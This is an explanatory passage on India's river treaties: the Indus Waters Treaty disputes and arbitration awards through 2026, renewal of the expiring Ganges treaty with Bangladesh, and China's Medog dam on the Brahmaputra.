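The dispute over Baglihar, a 450-megawatt plant on the Chenab, was the first to reach a neutral expert. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, in 2005. In his decision of February 2007 he accepted most of India's design, including deep gates to control silt, because he thought the 1960 treaty should be read in the light of modern dam engineering. But he required India to cut the pondage from about 37.5 million cubic metres to 32.56 million, raise the turbine intake by three metres and lower the top of the dam by one and a half metres. Pakistan had calculated that the plant needed only 6.22 million cubic metres of pondage.

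The changes were modest, and Pakistan worried that if good engineering practice could loosen the treaty's limits, those limits would weaken as dams improved. In 2008, Pakistan also complained that India's first filling of the reservoir had cut the Chenab below the level the treaty required. The two commissioners settled that complaint in 2010.

The 330-megawatt Kishenganga plant diverts water from the Kishenganga River, which Pakistanis call the Neelum. A tunnel of roughly 23 kilometres carries the water to turbines near Wular Lake, where it joins the Jhelum. Pakistan still receives the water, but it bypasses the Neelum valley and a larger power plant Pakistan was building there. Pakistan took the case to a court of seven arbitrators in May 2010, and India took part. The court issued its final award on 20 December 2013, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Kishenganga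 Arbitration (Pakistan v. India)*.

The court let India divert the water but made it leave at least 9 cubic metres a second in the riverbed, or the whole flow when the river carried less than that. It also ruled out drawdown flushing by forbidding India to lower the reservoir below the dead storage level except in an unforeseen emergency, and applied this rule to future run-of-river plants on the western rivers. The ruling left Lafitte's decision on Baglihar in place but undercut his reasoning, since a deep gate is much harder to justify if it can't be used for flushing.

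Each government probably also learned from the two cases which forum suited it, because India had done well before an engineer and Pakistan had won the point it cared about most before a court.

### Two proceedings on the same plants

The next dispute covered the remaining questions about Kishenganga and the design of Ratle, an 850-megawatt plant on the Chenab. India planned about 24 million cubic metres of pondage at Ratle, but Pakistan thought the treaty allowed at most 8 million. They also disagreed about the spillways, the turbine intakes and the freeboard, which is the height of the dam wall above the full water level.

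Pakistan first asked for a neutral expert, then dropped that request and on 19 August 2016 asked for a court of arbitration. On 4 October India asked the World Bank for a neutral expert to answer essentially the same questions. The Bank paused both appointments that December, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025) recounts, and lifted the pause only in 2022. It then appointed Michel Lino, a French dam engineer, as neutral expert and Sean Murphy, an American law professor, as chairman of the court. India took part in the proceedings before Lino but boycotted the court. It did not name its two arbitrators, so the court has five members instead of seven.

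India argues that the court is illegal, first because the treaty's steps were not followed in order. A court normally hears a question on the neutral expert's list only if the expert decides that it is not an engineering question. Nearly everything in dispute at Ratle and Kishenganga concerns dam design, so on this reading Pakistan skipped a step and the World Bank had no authority to help it do so. India also objects that two bodies working on the same question may give incompatible answers, each of them binding. The Bank had some sympathy with this objection, and warned when it made the appointments that running both processes at once posed "practical and legal challenges", according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026). India can also fairly complain that the court judged its own legitimacy.

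In July 2023 the court unanimously rejected these objections, which India had made in letters to the Bank. By ratifying the treaty, both countries had accepted its rule that a court of arbitration can decide questions about its own competence. Pakistan also benefited from having asked for a court weeks before India asked for an expert. In 2025 the court added that a question need not go to an expert before a court can rule on it.

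India's reading has some basis. The treaty seems to favor having engineers settle engineering questions, and the Bank probably would not have hesitated for almost six years if the answer had been obvious. But the treaty gives the court the power to decide its own competence, while under India's reading each government would decide for itself. Either government could then escape any award by declaring the court illegal, which would leave very little of the compulsory arbitration that the drafters carefully protected against boycotts.

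In January 2023, meanwhile, India sent Pakistan a formal notice seeking changes to the treaty, mainly to how the two countries settle disputes. A second notice in August 2024 asked for a much broader review, citing population growth, India's need for clean energy and the effects of terrorism in Kashmir. Pakistan preferred to raise such matters in the Permanent Indus Commission, and no negotiation began. Any change needed Pakistan's consent, and Pakistan had little reason to reopen a treaty that limited what India could do upstream.

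### The abeyance of April 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day an Indian cabinet committee announced that the treaty would be held in abeyance "until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably abjures its ...". Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. The two countries fought for four days in May, and the ceasefire did not restore the treaty.

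The word "abeyance" does not appear in the treaty. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) reports that Naho Mirumachi, who studies river politics at King's College London, considers the word deliberately ambiguous. It implies that India could resume the treaty if Pakistan changed its behaviour. India has not said how it would judge compliance, however, and proving that Pakistan had changed "irrevocably" would be nearly impossible. In June 2025 Amit Shah, India's home minister, said that India would never restore the treaty and would take the water to Rajasthan by canal. In *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters* (Krishnan, 2026), Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner in Islamabad, also expects India not to revive the treaty in its present form, and describes the abeyance as a new lever to press Pakistan on terrorism.

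Some cooperation had stopped well before the attack. After gunmen attacked an Indian army base in September 2016, India postponed the commission's meetings for several months. A separate 1989 arrangement for sharing flood-season data lapsed in 2019, and the commission has not met since May 2022. The abeyance ended the routine exchange of river data, which had continued until then, and Pakistan's access to Indian dam sites. The Institute of New Europe's *Abeyance Not Permanent Suspension* lists data on storage, dam releases and floods among the losses. India did warn Pakistan of floods in August 2025, but it sent the warnings through its embassy on what it called humanitarian grounds, making clear that Pakistan could not demand them.

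India also began operating its dams in ways the treaty had prevented. In early May 2025 it flushed silt from Baglihar and Salal without first telling Pakistan. Pakistani officials reported that the Chenab at Marala, just inside Pakistan, fell from about 35,000 cubic feet a second to about 3,100 within a day. The flow recovered within days, but Pakistan complained of more abrupt swings that December. India also continued building four plants on the Chenab and its tributaries, and revived plans for a much larger one at Sawalkot. In June 2026 its foreign ministry rejected Pakistani criticism of further flushing at Salal and of a tunnel to link the Chenab to the Beas, an eastern river, according to IANS's *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism* (2026).

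India could suspend the treaty without losing much because Pakistan had already done its part. By the early 1970s Pakistan had built its replacement canals, and India controlled the eastern rivers physically as well as legally. Pakistan was no longer providing anything under the treaty that it could withhold if India broke the agreement. India's restraint on the western rivers therefore depended on its reputation, the risk of war and its lack of large dams there.

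The World Bank had also lost most of its influence because India could now finance its own dams. In May 2025 Ajay Banga, the Bank's president, said that the treaty had no provision for suspension, but that the Bank was only a facilitator and would not intervene.

### New limits on dam design

India had hoped that the abeyance would also stop the arbitration, but in June 2025 the court unanimously decided that it did not. The treaty has no provision for one party to suspend it, and under a settled rule of international law, a court that has jurisdiction when a case begins does not lose it because of what a party does later. The court reasoned that compulsory arbitration would be of little use if a losing state could stop it. It said the same would apply to any competence Lino had, even though India had started the proceedings before him. India nevertheless stayed away from Lino's meeting in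 Vienna that November.

The award of 8 August 2025 dealt with the general rules for India's plants and left Ratle and Kishenganga for later. The court held that India must let the western rivers flow and should read the exceptions for hydropower strictly. India may still build plants that work, but it must start from the treaty's limits and apply modern engineering only within them. Lafitte had used modern practice to interpret the limits themselves. His decision still binds both countries at Baglihar. However, the court ruled that a neutral expert's decision is not a precedent for other plants, while a court's award can cover every future plant on the western rivers.

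India should therefore design its dams without low outlets or gated spillways unless it can show that the site makes them necessary. Higher construction costs do not make a gated spillway necessary. India has to prove that its design complies and consult Pakistan early enough for objections to change the plans.

The court ruled against Pakistan on pondage by four votes to one. Pakistan had proposed limiting pondage, in millions of cubic metres, to 0.0432 times the river's low flow in cubic metres a second, which equals twelve hours of low flow. India's method also took account of turbine size and the timing of electricity demand, and usually gave a larger figure. The court preferred an approach closer to India's, noting that Pakistan's own commissioner, who had taken part in the treaty negotiations, had accepted this method in 1968 when he objected to other features of India's first plants.

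The court also pointed out that the treaty requires a plant to pass each week's water downstream within the same week, and between 30 and 130 per cent of each day's inflow on the same day, with some exceptions. These limits would be almost pointless if the pondage were as small as Pakistan wanted.

The pondage limit depends heavily on how it is calculated. On a river with a low flow of 100 cubic metres a second, or 8.64 million cubic metres a day, Pakistan's formula allows 4.32 million cubic metres. If a plant there releases only 30 per cent of the inflow on Saturday and Sunday, when demand is lower, and runs harder from Monday to Friday, it stores 70 per cent of two days' flow, about 12.1 million cubic metres. The treaty lets India build twice the pondage the plant needs, so the limit is then 24.2 million, more than five times Pakistan's figure.

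India could therefore justify a larger pool by inventing a convenient operating schedule. The court's unanimous award of 15 May 2026, summarised in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), requires India to base its calculation on a realistic forecast of how it will run the plant. A schedule is acceptable if it supplies electricity at the daily and weekly peaks and follows actual demand from day to day. India must justify any other schedule with data. The design must also leave enough water in the river to prevent significant environmental harm in Pakistan. India's foreign ministry called the award null and void.

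### The ruling of 31 August 2026

The earlier awards had not settled whether the abeyance was lawful. Pakistan asked the court to decide this, and in March 2026 also asked it to restrict work at Ratle. Pakistan argued its case over three days in April. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026), India did not reply to the court's invitation, so the court reconstructed India's arguments from its letters and its officials' public statements.

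All five arbitrators ruled on 31 August that the treaty remains fully in force. They took "abeyance" to mean either suspension or termination, since international law has no third category, and looked for any grounds that would allow India to do either alone. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) covers these grounds.

India had described the abeyance as an exercise of its sovereignty. The court answered that sovereignty does not release a state from treaties it has chosen to sign, and the Indus treaty does not allow either side to withdraw on its own.

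The court then considered material breach, a serious violation by one party that can entitle the other to suspend a treaty. India had complained that Pakistan would not renegotiate. The court found that the treaty imposes no duty to renegotiate and that Pakistan had offered in letters to discuss adjustments. India had also complained that Pakistan obstructed Indian plants with objections and lawsuits. But the treaty gives Pakistan the right to object and to go to arbitration, and India had not claimed that Pakistan was abusing the procedure.

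India's stated reason for suspending the treaty in April 2025 was terrorism. The court did not decide whether Pakistan was responsible, but ruled that supporting terrorism would not breach this treaty, which deals only with the use of the rivers. It also saw no evidence that attacks had stopped India from building on the western rivers, where India has completed several plants and is working on more.

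This is the part of the ruling that Indians are least likely to accept. India argues that a treaty whose preamble says it was made "in a spirit of goodwill and friendship" cannot survive decades of violence. The argument has political force, but the Indus treaty was written for hostile neighbours, and accepting the argument as law would make almost any treaty between such neighbours conditional on their general behaviour.

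A fundamental change of circumstances can also end a treaty, but only if the parties could not have foreseen the change, if the old circumstances were essential to their consent, and if the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. India pointed to its larger population, its energy needs, better dam technology, climate change and terrorism. The court found that none of these met all three conditions; population growth, for instance, was foreseeable in 1960.

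The court also considered whether war could justify the suspension. It found that the two countries were not in an armed conflict at the time of the ruling, and that a treaty of this kind would continue during one, as the Indus treaty had through several wars since 1960.

The last possible justification was a countermeasure, which international law sometimes allows a state to take by temporarily breaking an obligation to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. India's announcement fits this category best because it tied the suspension to a change in Pakistan's behaviour. But a countermeasure must respect human rights, leave the state able to resume its obligations, and keep the procedures for settling disputes intact. The court found that the suspension met none of these conditions. Its finding on the second is perhaps the most open to argument, since India could resume sharing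 data at any time, although it could not easily remove a dam built during the suspension.

The court was more cautious about Ratle. It left Lino to decide whether the design complies with the treaty, but it wanted to ensure that his decision could still affect what India built. According to a passage that the Permanent Court of Arbitration published from his proceedings, India had scheduled the spillway and intake works from the end of 2025 to the second half of 2027, and he could reasonably be expected to decide in 2027. By then India might have poured most of the concrete. The court therefore ordered India not to pour concrete for the intake structure, or for the dam wall above a certain level, until 90 days after Lino's decision. It also told India to report any changes to the construction schedule. It refused Pakistan's requests for two other measures, which it considered unnecessary.

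### How much water India can hold back

No court can physically enforce a ruling at the Ratle hydropower plant, so Pakistan's security depends largely on what India can physically do to the rivers. India would need different infrastructure to divert water permanently than to change when it arrives.

To reduce the annual volume reaching Pakistan, India would have to irrigate much more land along the western rivers or carry water out of their valleys. These rivers bring Pakistan about 135 million acre-feet (167 cubic kilometres) a year. Much of that, including all of the Kabul river's flow, joins them outside India. A tunnel that carried 100 cubic metres a second all year would remove about 3.2 cubic kilometres, which is 2 per cent of the total but around a tenth of the Chenab's annual flow of some 32 cubic kilometres. A tunnel high in the mountains would have much less water to carry in winter.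 Diversion on this scale could seriously harm farmers who depend on the Chenab, but Pakistan would still receive nearly all of its water from the western rivers.

A dam is enough to change the timing of a river's flow. The table compares several volumes of water with the Chenab's flow near the border, using round figures of 200 cubic metres a second for a dry winter month and 2,000 for high summer.

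| Storage on the Chenab and its tributaries | Million cubic metres | Share of the Chenab's yearly flow | Equivalent winter flow | Equivalent summer flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baglihar, pondage | 33 | 0.1% | 2 days | 4.5 hours |
| Ratle, planned pondage | 24 | 0.07% | 1.4 days | 3 hours |
| Pakal Dul, usable storage | 108 | 0.3% | 6 days | 15 hours |
| All the storage the treaty allows there | 2,100 | 6.5% | 4 months | 12 days |

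India's existing reservoirs on the Chenab could hardly stop the river for a day in summer, when it carries most of its water. In winter they could hold it back for a few days at most before filling. India would also lose electricity while it kept the water from its turbines.

The fall in the river's flow in May 2025 was larger than Baglihar's pondage alone could explain. Pakistan reported a drop of roughly 900 cubic metres a second, and holding back that much water for a day takes about 78 million cubic metres of storage. India must have had much more empty space to fill than a normal day's operation would leave. Flushing the reservoir beforehand would have created that space. The limits on deep gates were meant to prevent India from cutting the flow downstream by emptying and refilling a reservoir in this way.

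A gap of even a few days in the Chenab's flow while farmers are sowing wheat in November or planting summer crops in May can do damage that a later surge does not repair. Pakistan has no large reservoir on the river to fill such a gap, though canals can bring some water from the Jhelum. Without India's data, Pakistan's canal managers cannot tell whether a sudden drop will last a day or a week.

A chain of dams under one operator could affect Pakistan's water supply more than any single dam. John Briscoe, a water engineer who had worked for the World Bank in the region, warned in 2010 that the combined storage of all India's planned plants could let it cut Pakistan's supply in the planting season. India still largely lacks that storage. Pakal Dul, on a tributary of the Chenab, will be its first real storage dam on the western rivers. Early in 2026, India's power ministry wanted Pakal Dul and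 a smaller plant at Kiru finished by that December. It set 2028 as the target for the Ratle and Kwar plants. Sawalkot will take longer.

Large reservoirs are even further off. India had built almost none of the 3.6 million acre-feet of storage that the treaty permits, so until now terrain and budget have limited it more than the treaty has. Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, concludes that the abeyance has given India more freedom to work on the western rivers, but that large-scale storage or diversion remains years away. Uttam Kumar Sinha, an Indian specialist on the treaty whom Krishnan interviewed, estimates that it will take years or decades, given the cost, the difficult mountain sites and the domestic approvals required.

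The abeyance is therefore more dangerous to Pakistan in the long run than now. While India does not accept the design limits, it can put deep gates and larger pools into each new dam, and Pakistan would have to live with those dams even if India later returned to the treaty. India would also return in a stronger position, since each new dam increases what Pakistan would have to concede to reach an agreement, as in the example of the ten units.

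### After the ruling

India rejected the ruling on the day it appeared. Its foreign ministry said the court had no jurisdiction over India's sovereign decisions and the treaty remained in abeyance. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the award vindicated his country. Pakistan then circulated a letter about the award to UN Security Council members. India dismissed the letter on 22 September.

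Krishnan's other interviewees disagree about what Pakistan has gained. Shanthie Mariet D'Souza, a South Asia analyst, thinks nothing has materially changed for India, because nobody can enforce the award. Ayesha Siddiqa, a Pakistani political scientist, agrees that the court cannot impose its ruling but thinks the ruling gives Pakistan a moral edge and will make India's position harder to defend abroad. Sinha told Business Standard that international sympathy could bring Pakistan aid and the support of the United States and European countries.

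The award may matter more to outsiders than to either government. Foreign lenders, insurers and equipment makers now have to consider whether to help build a dam where an international court has told India to stop pouring concrete. But their reluctance would constrain India less than it would have in the 1950s, when India needed foreign money. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026), by a Pakistani researcher, describes the result as a treaty that is legally in force but increasingly dysfunctional in practice.

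At the start of December 2026, India still held the treaty in abeyance, and Lino, the neutral expert, had not ruled on the two plants. His decision is due by July 2027. India asked for a neutral expert to judge Ratle in 2016, and his authority does not depend on the court India calls illegal. If he finds that Ratle's design breaks the treaty, India will have to reject the forum it asked for or change a dam it may already have largely built.

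## The Ganges and the Brahmaputra: India as upstream and downstream state

India is the upstream state on the Ganges, as it is on the Indus, but no bank or foreign government has brokered or paid for an agreement on the Ganges, so Bangladesh, where the river is called the Padma, has had to bargain with India directly. Their treaty expires on 12 December 2026. On the Brahmaputra, India is downstream of China and asks it for much the same things that Bangladesh and Pakistan ask of India.

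### Farakka and the first agreements

The Farakka Barrage is a long row of gates across the Ganges in West Bengal, about 18 kilometres upstream of the border with Bangladesh. India built it to save the port of Calcutta (now Kolkata), which lies on a silted-up branch of the river called the Hooghly. A canal at Farakka can send up to 40,000 cubic feet of water a second (cusecs), or about 1,130 cubic metres a second, into the Hooghly to flush out the silt. The barrage cannot hold back a monsoon flood, but in late April, when the river is usually at its lowest, the canal can take about two thirds of the flow.

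Pakistan, which governed Bangladesh until 1971, began talks with India about the project in 1951. Neither Pakistan nor Bangladesh ever accepted that India could open the barrage without first agreeing how to share the water, as India's government acknowledged to the Parliament of India (1977). In May 1974, the prime ministers of India and Bangladesh promised to settle the dry-season shares before the barrage opened. They had not done so by April 1975, when Bangladesh agreed to a trial in which India would divert 11,000 to 16,000 cusecs until the end of May. After the trial ended, India kept diverting water through the next two dry seasons without Bangladesh's agreement.

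Bangladesh could not afford to buy the water and had no way to force India to release it, so it took the dispute to the United Nations General Assembly in 1976. India objected to involving outsiders. In November the Assembly adopted a consensus statement under which the two countries would meet urgently in Dhaka. The statement set no terms, and the first talks failed. In March 1977 Indian voters replaced Indira Gandhi's government with one that wanted better relations with its neighbours. Negotiators then initialled an agreement at midnight on 30 September, and ministers signed it on 5 November, according to Parua's *The Ganga*. The appeal probably made the dispute more embarrassing for India, but the change of government better explains the timing.

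The 1977 agreement set each country's share for every ten-day period from January to May. For the last ten days of April it assumed a flow of 55,000 cusecs and gave Bangladesh 34,500 and India 20,500. A guarantee clause entitled Bangladesh to at least 80 per cent of its scheduled share, however low the river fell. In late April that meant 27,600 cusecs, so if only 40,000 reached Farakka, India would receive 12,400.

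The agreement ran for only five years. As it was about to end in 1982, the leaders of Bangladesh and India declared that it had not proved suitable for a lasting solution. They replaced it with an eighteen-month memorandum that kept similar shares but dropped the guarantee. Another memorandum in 1985 covered three more dry seasons. After 1988 there was no agreement, and India again decided alone how much to release. In March 1993 the flow at Hardinge Bridge, the main gauge on the Bangladeshi side, fell below 10,000 cusecs.

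### The 1996 treaty

Sheikh Hasina, who was on good terms with India, became prime minister of Bangladesh in June 1996. India had a new coalition government whose foreign minister, I. K. Gujral, believed that India should make concessions to its smaller neighbours without demanding equal ones in return. The two countries signed a thirty-year treaty that December. Their ambassadors then sent it to the United Nations, where Bangladesh had complained twenty years earlier, and in their letter credited "effective bilateral negotiations" (Chowdhury and Shah (1997), in *Letter dated 17 December 1996*).

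The treaty covers 1 January to 31 May and divides whatever water reaches Farakka in each ten-day period. The formula, in the Governments of Bangladesh and India's *Sharing of the Ganga/Ganges Waters at Farakka*, has three bands:

| Flow at Farakka (cusecs) | India | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 or less | Half | Half |
| 70,000 to 75,000 | The rest | 35,000 |
| 75,000 or more | 40,000 | The rest |

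At a flow of 60,000 cusecs, India and Bangladesh each get 30,000. At 72,000, Bangladesh gets 35,000 and India 37,000. At 90,000, India gets 40,000, which is all its canal can carry, and Bangladesh gets 50,000.

During the six driest periods, from 11 March to 10 May, the countries also take turns receiving a guaranteed 35,000 cusecs. Bangladesh's turns are 11 to 20 March, 1 to 10 April and 21 to 30 April, and India's are the other three periods. If the flow stays at 60,000 cusecs, Bangladesh gets 35,000 in one period and 25,000 in the next, instead of 30,000 in both. Its total over the two months hardly changes. Each side gets a larger flow in its own turns, which may be useful for flushing a port or filling irrigation canals, but a smaller one in the other's.

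This guarantee is much weaker than the one in the 1977 agreement. If the flow falls below 50,000 cusecs, the treaty only requires the governments to consult immediately and make emergency adjustments on the basis of "equity, fair play and no harm to either party". It does not specify how much water India must release during the talks. Another article requires India to release at least 90 per cent of Bangladesh's share if the two fail to agree after a periodic review, but that share falls with the river's flow. At 40,000 cusecs, Bangladesh's share would be half, or 20,000, and 90 per cent of that would be 18,000, whereas the 1977 clause would have given Bangladesh 27,600 in late April.

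Bangladesh thus gave up a guaranteed minimum but gained a much longer agreement. A guaranteed minimum makes the upstream state absorb most of the shortage in a drought, so that state is most tempted to break the agreement when its neighbour most needs the water. Equal shares divide the shortage between the two states, and India may have found them easier to accept for thirty years.

The treaty also leaves India largely free to use the river above Farakka. India promised to make "every effort" to protect the flow at its 1949–1988 average, but accepted no limit on irrigation in the Indian states upstream. If 90,000 cusecs would have reached the barrage and farmers upstream take 10,000, India's canal still gets its 40,000 and Bangladesh loses the entire 10,000. If the flow would have been 60,000, the same withdrawal reduces each country's share at Farakka by 5,000, but India as a whole still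 gains 5,000.

Joint teams measure the water at Farakka and Hardinge Bridge, so neither side has to rely on the other's figures. Disputes go from a joint committee to the Joint Rivers Commission, a standing body of the two governments, and then to the governments themselves, which must settle them "by mutual discussion". There is no neutral expert or court like those in the Indus treaty, so Bangladesh cannot take a complaint to anyone outside the two governments. In a 2019 review of the years from 1997 to 2016, Kazi Saidur Rahman and colleagues found that Bangladesh had not received its guaranteed share about 65 per cent of the time in the critical dry periods.

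The ADB's *Sharing of the Ganga/Ganges Waters at Farakka* criticises the treaty for dividing the flow without sharing the value of the river's uses. Bangladesh pays nothing for the water, so the treaty does not fit the simple bargain in which a downstream state compensates an upstream one for using less. The benefits India got in return were mostly unrelated to the river. It wanted a friendly government in Dhaka, and under Hasina's later governments it also got help against insurgents and transit routes to its north-eastern states. None of this was in the treaty, so Bangladesh could not count on the water if the wider relationship worsened.

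### Where renewal stands

The relationship soured in August 2024, when an uprising drove Hasina from office and she fled to India. A Bangladeshi court has since sentenced her to death in absentia, and Dhaka wants her extradited. Tarique Rahman became prime minister after elections in February 2026.

His government wrote to India in June asking for formal talks on renewing the treaty, asked in August for a technical committee, and wrote again in November, according to the Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu (2026). ANI's *India Says Ganga Treaty Talks via Bilateral Mechanism* (2026) reported in August that an Indian parliamentary committee had also urged India's government to start talks without delay. On 6 December, six days before the treaty was due to expire, formal talks had still not begun and there was no decision on renewal, according to The New Indian Express' *Bangladesh 'eager' for India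 talks as Ganges treaty nears expiry* (2026). India insists on using the Joint Rivers Commission. Bangladesh replies that the commission can discuss the river but cannot conclude a binding treaty.

Bangladesh wants a guaranteed amount of water. In October its water minister, Shahid Uddin Chowdhury Annee, asked for an explicit clause like the one in the 1977 agreement, according to Webindia123's *Bangladesh unrest stems from internal developments* (2026).

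India wants more water. *Delhi corners Dhaka with water diplomacy* (Choubey, 2026) cites unnamed officials who said India needs at least 5,000 cusecs more in the dry season to clear silt from Kolkata's port and keep salt water out of the Sundarbans, the mangrove delta it shares with Bangladesh. India also wants water for a power station. An extra 5,000 cusecs would raise the flow India receives in its guaranteed periods from 35,000 to 40,000 cusecs, enough to fill the canal. The officials said India planned to let the treaty lapse but would keep releasing the same amounts for now as a sign of goodwill.

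The Indian states of Bihar and West Bengal complain that the treaty hurts them. Its formula divides the water that actually arrives. Average flows from 1949 to 1988 matter mainly because India promised to try to maintain them, which could discourage new irrigation upstream. The common complaint that the formula relies on those old flows, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Bangladesh dismisses India’s concerns on Ganga Water Treaty* (2026), is therefore only partly right. Bihar's farmers may have a real grievance about India's promise, but updating the averages would not give Bangladesh the guaranteed minimum flow it wants.

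Some Indians would also tie renewal to Bangladesh's foreign policy. In *Ganga Treaty*, Singh (2026) argues that India should reconsider the treaty because Bangladesh is moving closer to Pakistan. The approaching deadline makes this kind of issue linkage easier for the upstream state, because India can apply pressure by not signing.

### How expiry changes the bargain

After 12 December, India will no longer have to follow the formula. The Lowy Institute's *Ganges treaty expiry tests a fragile bilateral relationship* (2026) points out that this does not automatically allow India to stop releasing water. The customary rules on equitable use and significant harm still apply, but they do not specify a flow in cusecs, and Bangladesh has no agreed court in which to enforce them.

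The capacity of India's canal at Farakka also limits how much water India can take. The table compares the treaty's basic formula, leaving out the alternating guarantee, with what would happen if India filled the canal first.

| Flow at Farakka (cusecs) | India, with treaty | Bangladesh, with treaty | India, canal full | Bangladesh, canal full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
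| 60,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 72,000 | 37,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 |
| 90,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

The treaty makes no difference at the barrage when the river is high. Hindustan Times' *India-Bangladesh Ganga water treaty nears expiry* (2026) notes that the last sharing season under the treaty ended in May. The next would begin on 1 January. On the 1949–1988 averages, the flow stays above 75,000 cusecs until the end of February, so Bangladesh would lose little before March. From 11 March to 10 May, it would lose about a quarter of its treaty water if India kept the canal full. The loss would be worst in the last ten days of April, when Bangladesh would get about 21,000 cusecs instead of 35,000. All these losses would be greater in a dry year.

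The two governments therefore have roughly three months after the expiry before much water is at stake. India can wait longer. It gives up some water through voluntary releases in the meantime, but it can reduce them at any time without breaching a treaty, and that possibility gives it leverage.

Bangladesh is trying to improve its outside option. It has approved a US$2.8 billion barrage on the Padma to ease shortages, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh presses India before Ganges water treaty expires* (2026). The barrage could store some monsoon water for the dry season, but it will take years to build, so it cannot help in 2027. In 2025 Bangladesh also joined the UN's Water Convention, which predates the 1997 watercourses convention. India has not joined the Water Convention, so it has no obligations to Bangladesh under it. Dhaka's other leverage comes from trade, transit, security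 and its interest in Chinese help on the Teesta, another river it shares with India.

Each time a Ganges agreement has expired, the two sides have had to negotiate again with India in control of the gates. Bangladesh lost its guarantee at the first renewal, in 1982, and lost the whole agreement after 1988. The Indus treaty has no expiry date, so when India suspended it, Pakistan could go to court and win a ruling that the treaty remained in force. Bangladesh will have no such claim when the Ganges treaty expires on 13 December, because both countries accepted that date.

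A fixed term lets the parties adjust to a changing river, and India might never have signed a permanent treaty in 1996. But the treaty already provided for a review every five years. A clause keeping the old shares in force until the two sides agreed on new ones would have allowed the same adjustment without letting India gain from delay.

### India below China on the Brahmaputra

The Brahmaputra rises in Tibet, where it is called the Yarlung Tsangpo. It turns sharply through a deep gorge, enters the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh as the Siang, crosses Assam and continues into Bangladesh. In July 2025 China began building the Medog hydropower project at the bend, about 30 kilometres from the border with Arunachal Pradesh. *Nepal devastation puts China's giant dam under scrutiny* (Bishnu J, 2026) describes a plan for five dams that would use a drop of about 2,000 metres. The project's capacity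 of 60 gigawatts would be nearly three times that of China's Three Gorges Dam. China expects to finish it around 2033, at a cost of about 1.2 trillion yuan ($178 billion), according to *India Seeks China River Data as Tibet Mega Dam Sparks Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

India has no water-sharing treaty with China, but it had two memoranda on sharing river data, one for the Brahmaputra and one for the Sutlej. India's foreign minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that China supplied river measurements in the flood season under the Brahmaputra memorandum, which was signed in 2002 and renewed in 2008. In 2017, during a military standoff at Doklam in the Himalayas, China sent India no data, citing work on its gauging stations, but kept sending data to Bangladesh. The Sutlej memorandum expired in November 2020 and the Brahmaputra one in June 2023. China has sent no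 data for the Sutlej since 2022 or for the Brahmaputra since June 2023, again giving technical reasons, according to an Indian government answer reported in OrissaPOST.

Officials from India and China also meet in a river experts' group set up in 2006. Its sixteenth meeting took place in New Delhi on 22 and 23 April 2025, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The Pahalgam attack and India's announcement about the Indus treaty happened on the same two days. In August 2026 India pressed China to resume sharing the data and to provide details of its upstream projects. Later that month the two countries agreed to hold the next experts' meeting in September and to keep discussing data and the renewal of the memoranda, News On AIR (2026) reported.

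Indian fears about Medog range from lost water to a catastrophic flood. Pema Khandu, the chief minister of Arunachal Pradesh, has called the project a potential "water bomb". The gorge lies in one of the most earthquake-prone parts of the Himalayas. Even if the dams survived an earthquake, a landslide could block the river and then give way. In 2000 a landslide dam in Tibet burst and flooded parts of north-eastern India.

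The fear of losing the river altogether is harder to justify. Nilanjan Ghosh and Jayanta Bandyopadhyay, two Indian researchers on Himalayan rivers, put its annual flow at about 31 cubic kilometres at Nuxia, a gauge in Tibet above the gorge, and about 606 at Bahadurabad in Bangladesh. Heavy monsoon rain and large tributaries in India and Bhutan supply much of the difference.

Those figures understate China's share, because the river gains a good deal of water between Nuxia and the border. As a rough check, Medog's turbines would need about 60 cubic kilometres of water a year to generate the planned 300 billion kilowatt-hours from a 2,000-metre drop, assuming they are 90 per cent efficient. That is about a tenth of the flow at Bahadurabad. Other estimates put China's share as high as about a third. The share is much higher in Arunachal Pradesh, just below the border, and probably higher everywhere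 in the dry season.

A hydropower plant also has to let the water through to earn anything, but Medog could still change when the water arrives. Running all its turbines would take around 3,400 cubic metres a second, and switching them on and off with demand could make the Siang rise and fall sharply unless the lowest dam smoothed the flow. Holding back one day's flow at that rate would take about 0.3 cubic kilometres of storage. China has published little about the size of the reservoirs, so outsiders cannot calculate how many days or weeks it could hold back the river. Sharing gauge data and a schedule of releases would considerably reduce the danger downstream, and China would give up very little by doing so.

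India is also planning dams in Arunachal Pradesh, and The Sentinel's *Himalayan Hydropower Rivalry* (2026) puts their cost at 1.5 trillion rupees. A large reservoir on the Siang could absorb a sudden release from China and add water when the flow is low, but it would flood the land of local communities, many of whom oppose it. RANE's *India raises river data concerns with China over Tibet dam* (2026) forecasts that Medog will not be fully operational until the early to mid 2030s, which leaves India some years to build storage or negotiate.

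### Does the Indus suspension weaken India's case?

India describes itself to China as a downstream state with "considerable established user rights" to the shared rivers, according to The Assam Tribune's *India raises concerns over China's dam*. India asks China for transparency, consultation and no harm to downstream interests. Critics of the Indus suspension argue that India has undermined this position by no longer sharing data or consulting with Pakistan. If a government may stop cooperating on a river because of its neighbour's conduct elsewhere, China could cite its border dispute with India or India's hospitality to the Dalai Lama to justify doing the same. In November, an Indian foreign ministry official told Choubey that a downstream state has a duty "to respect the upper riparian state", a statement the critics could also cite.

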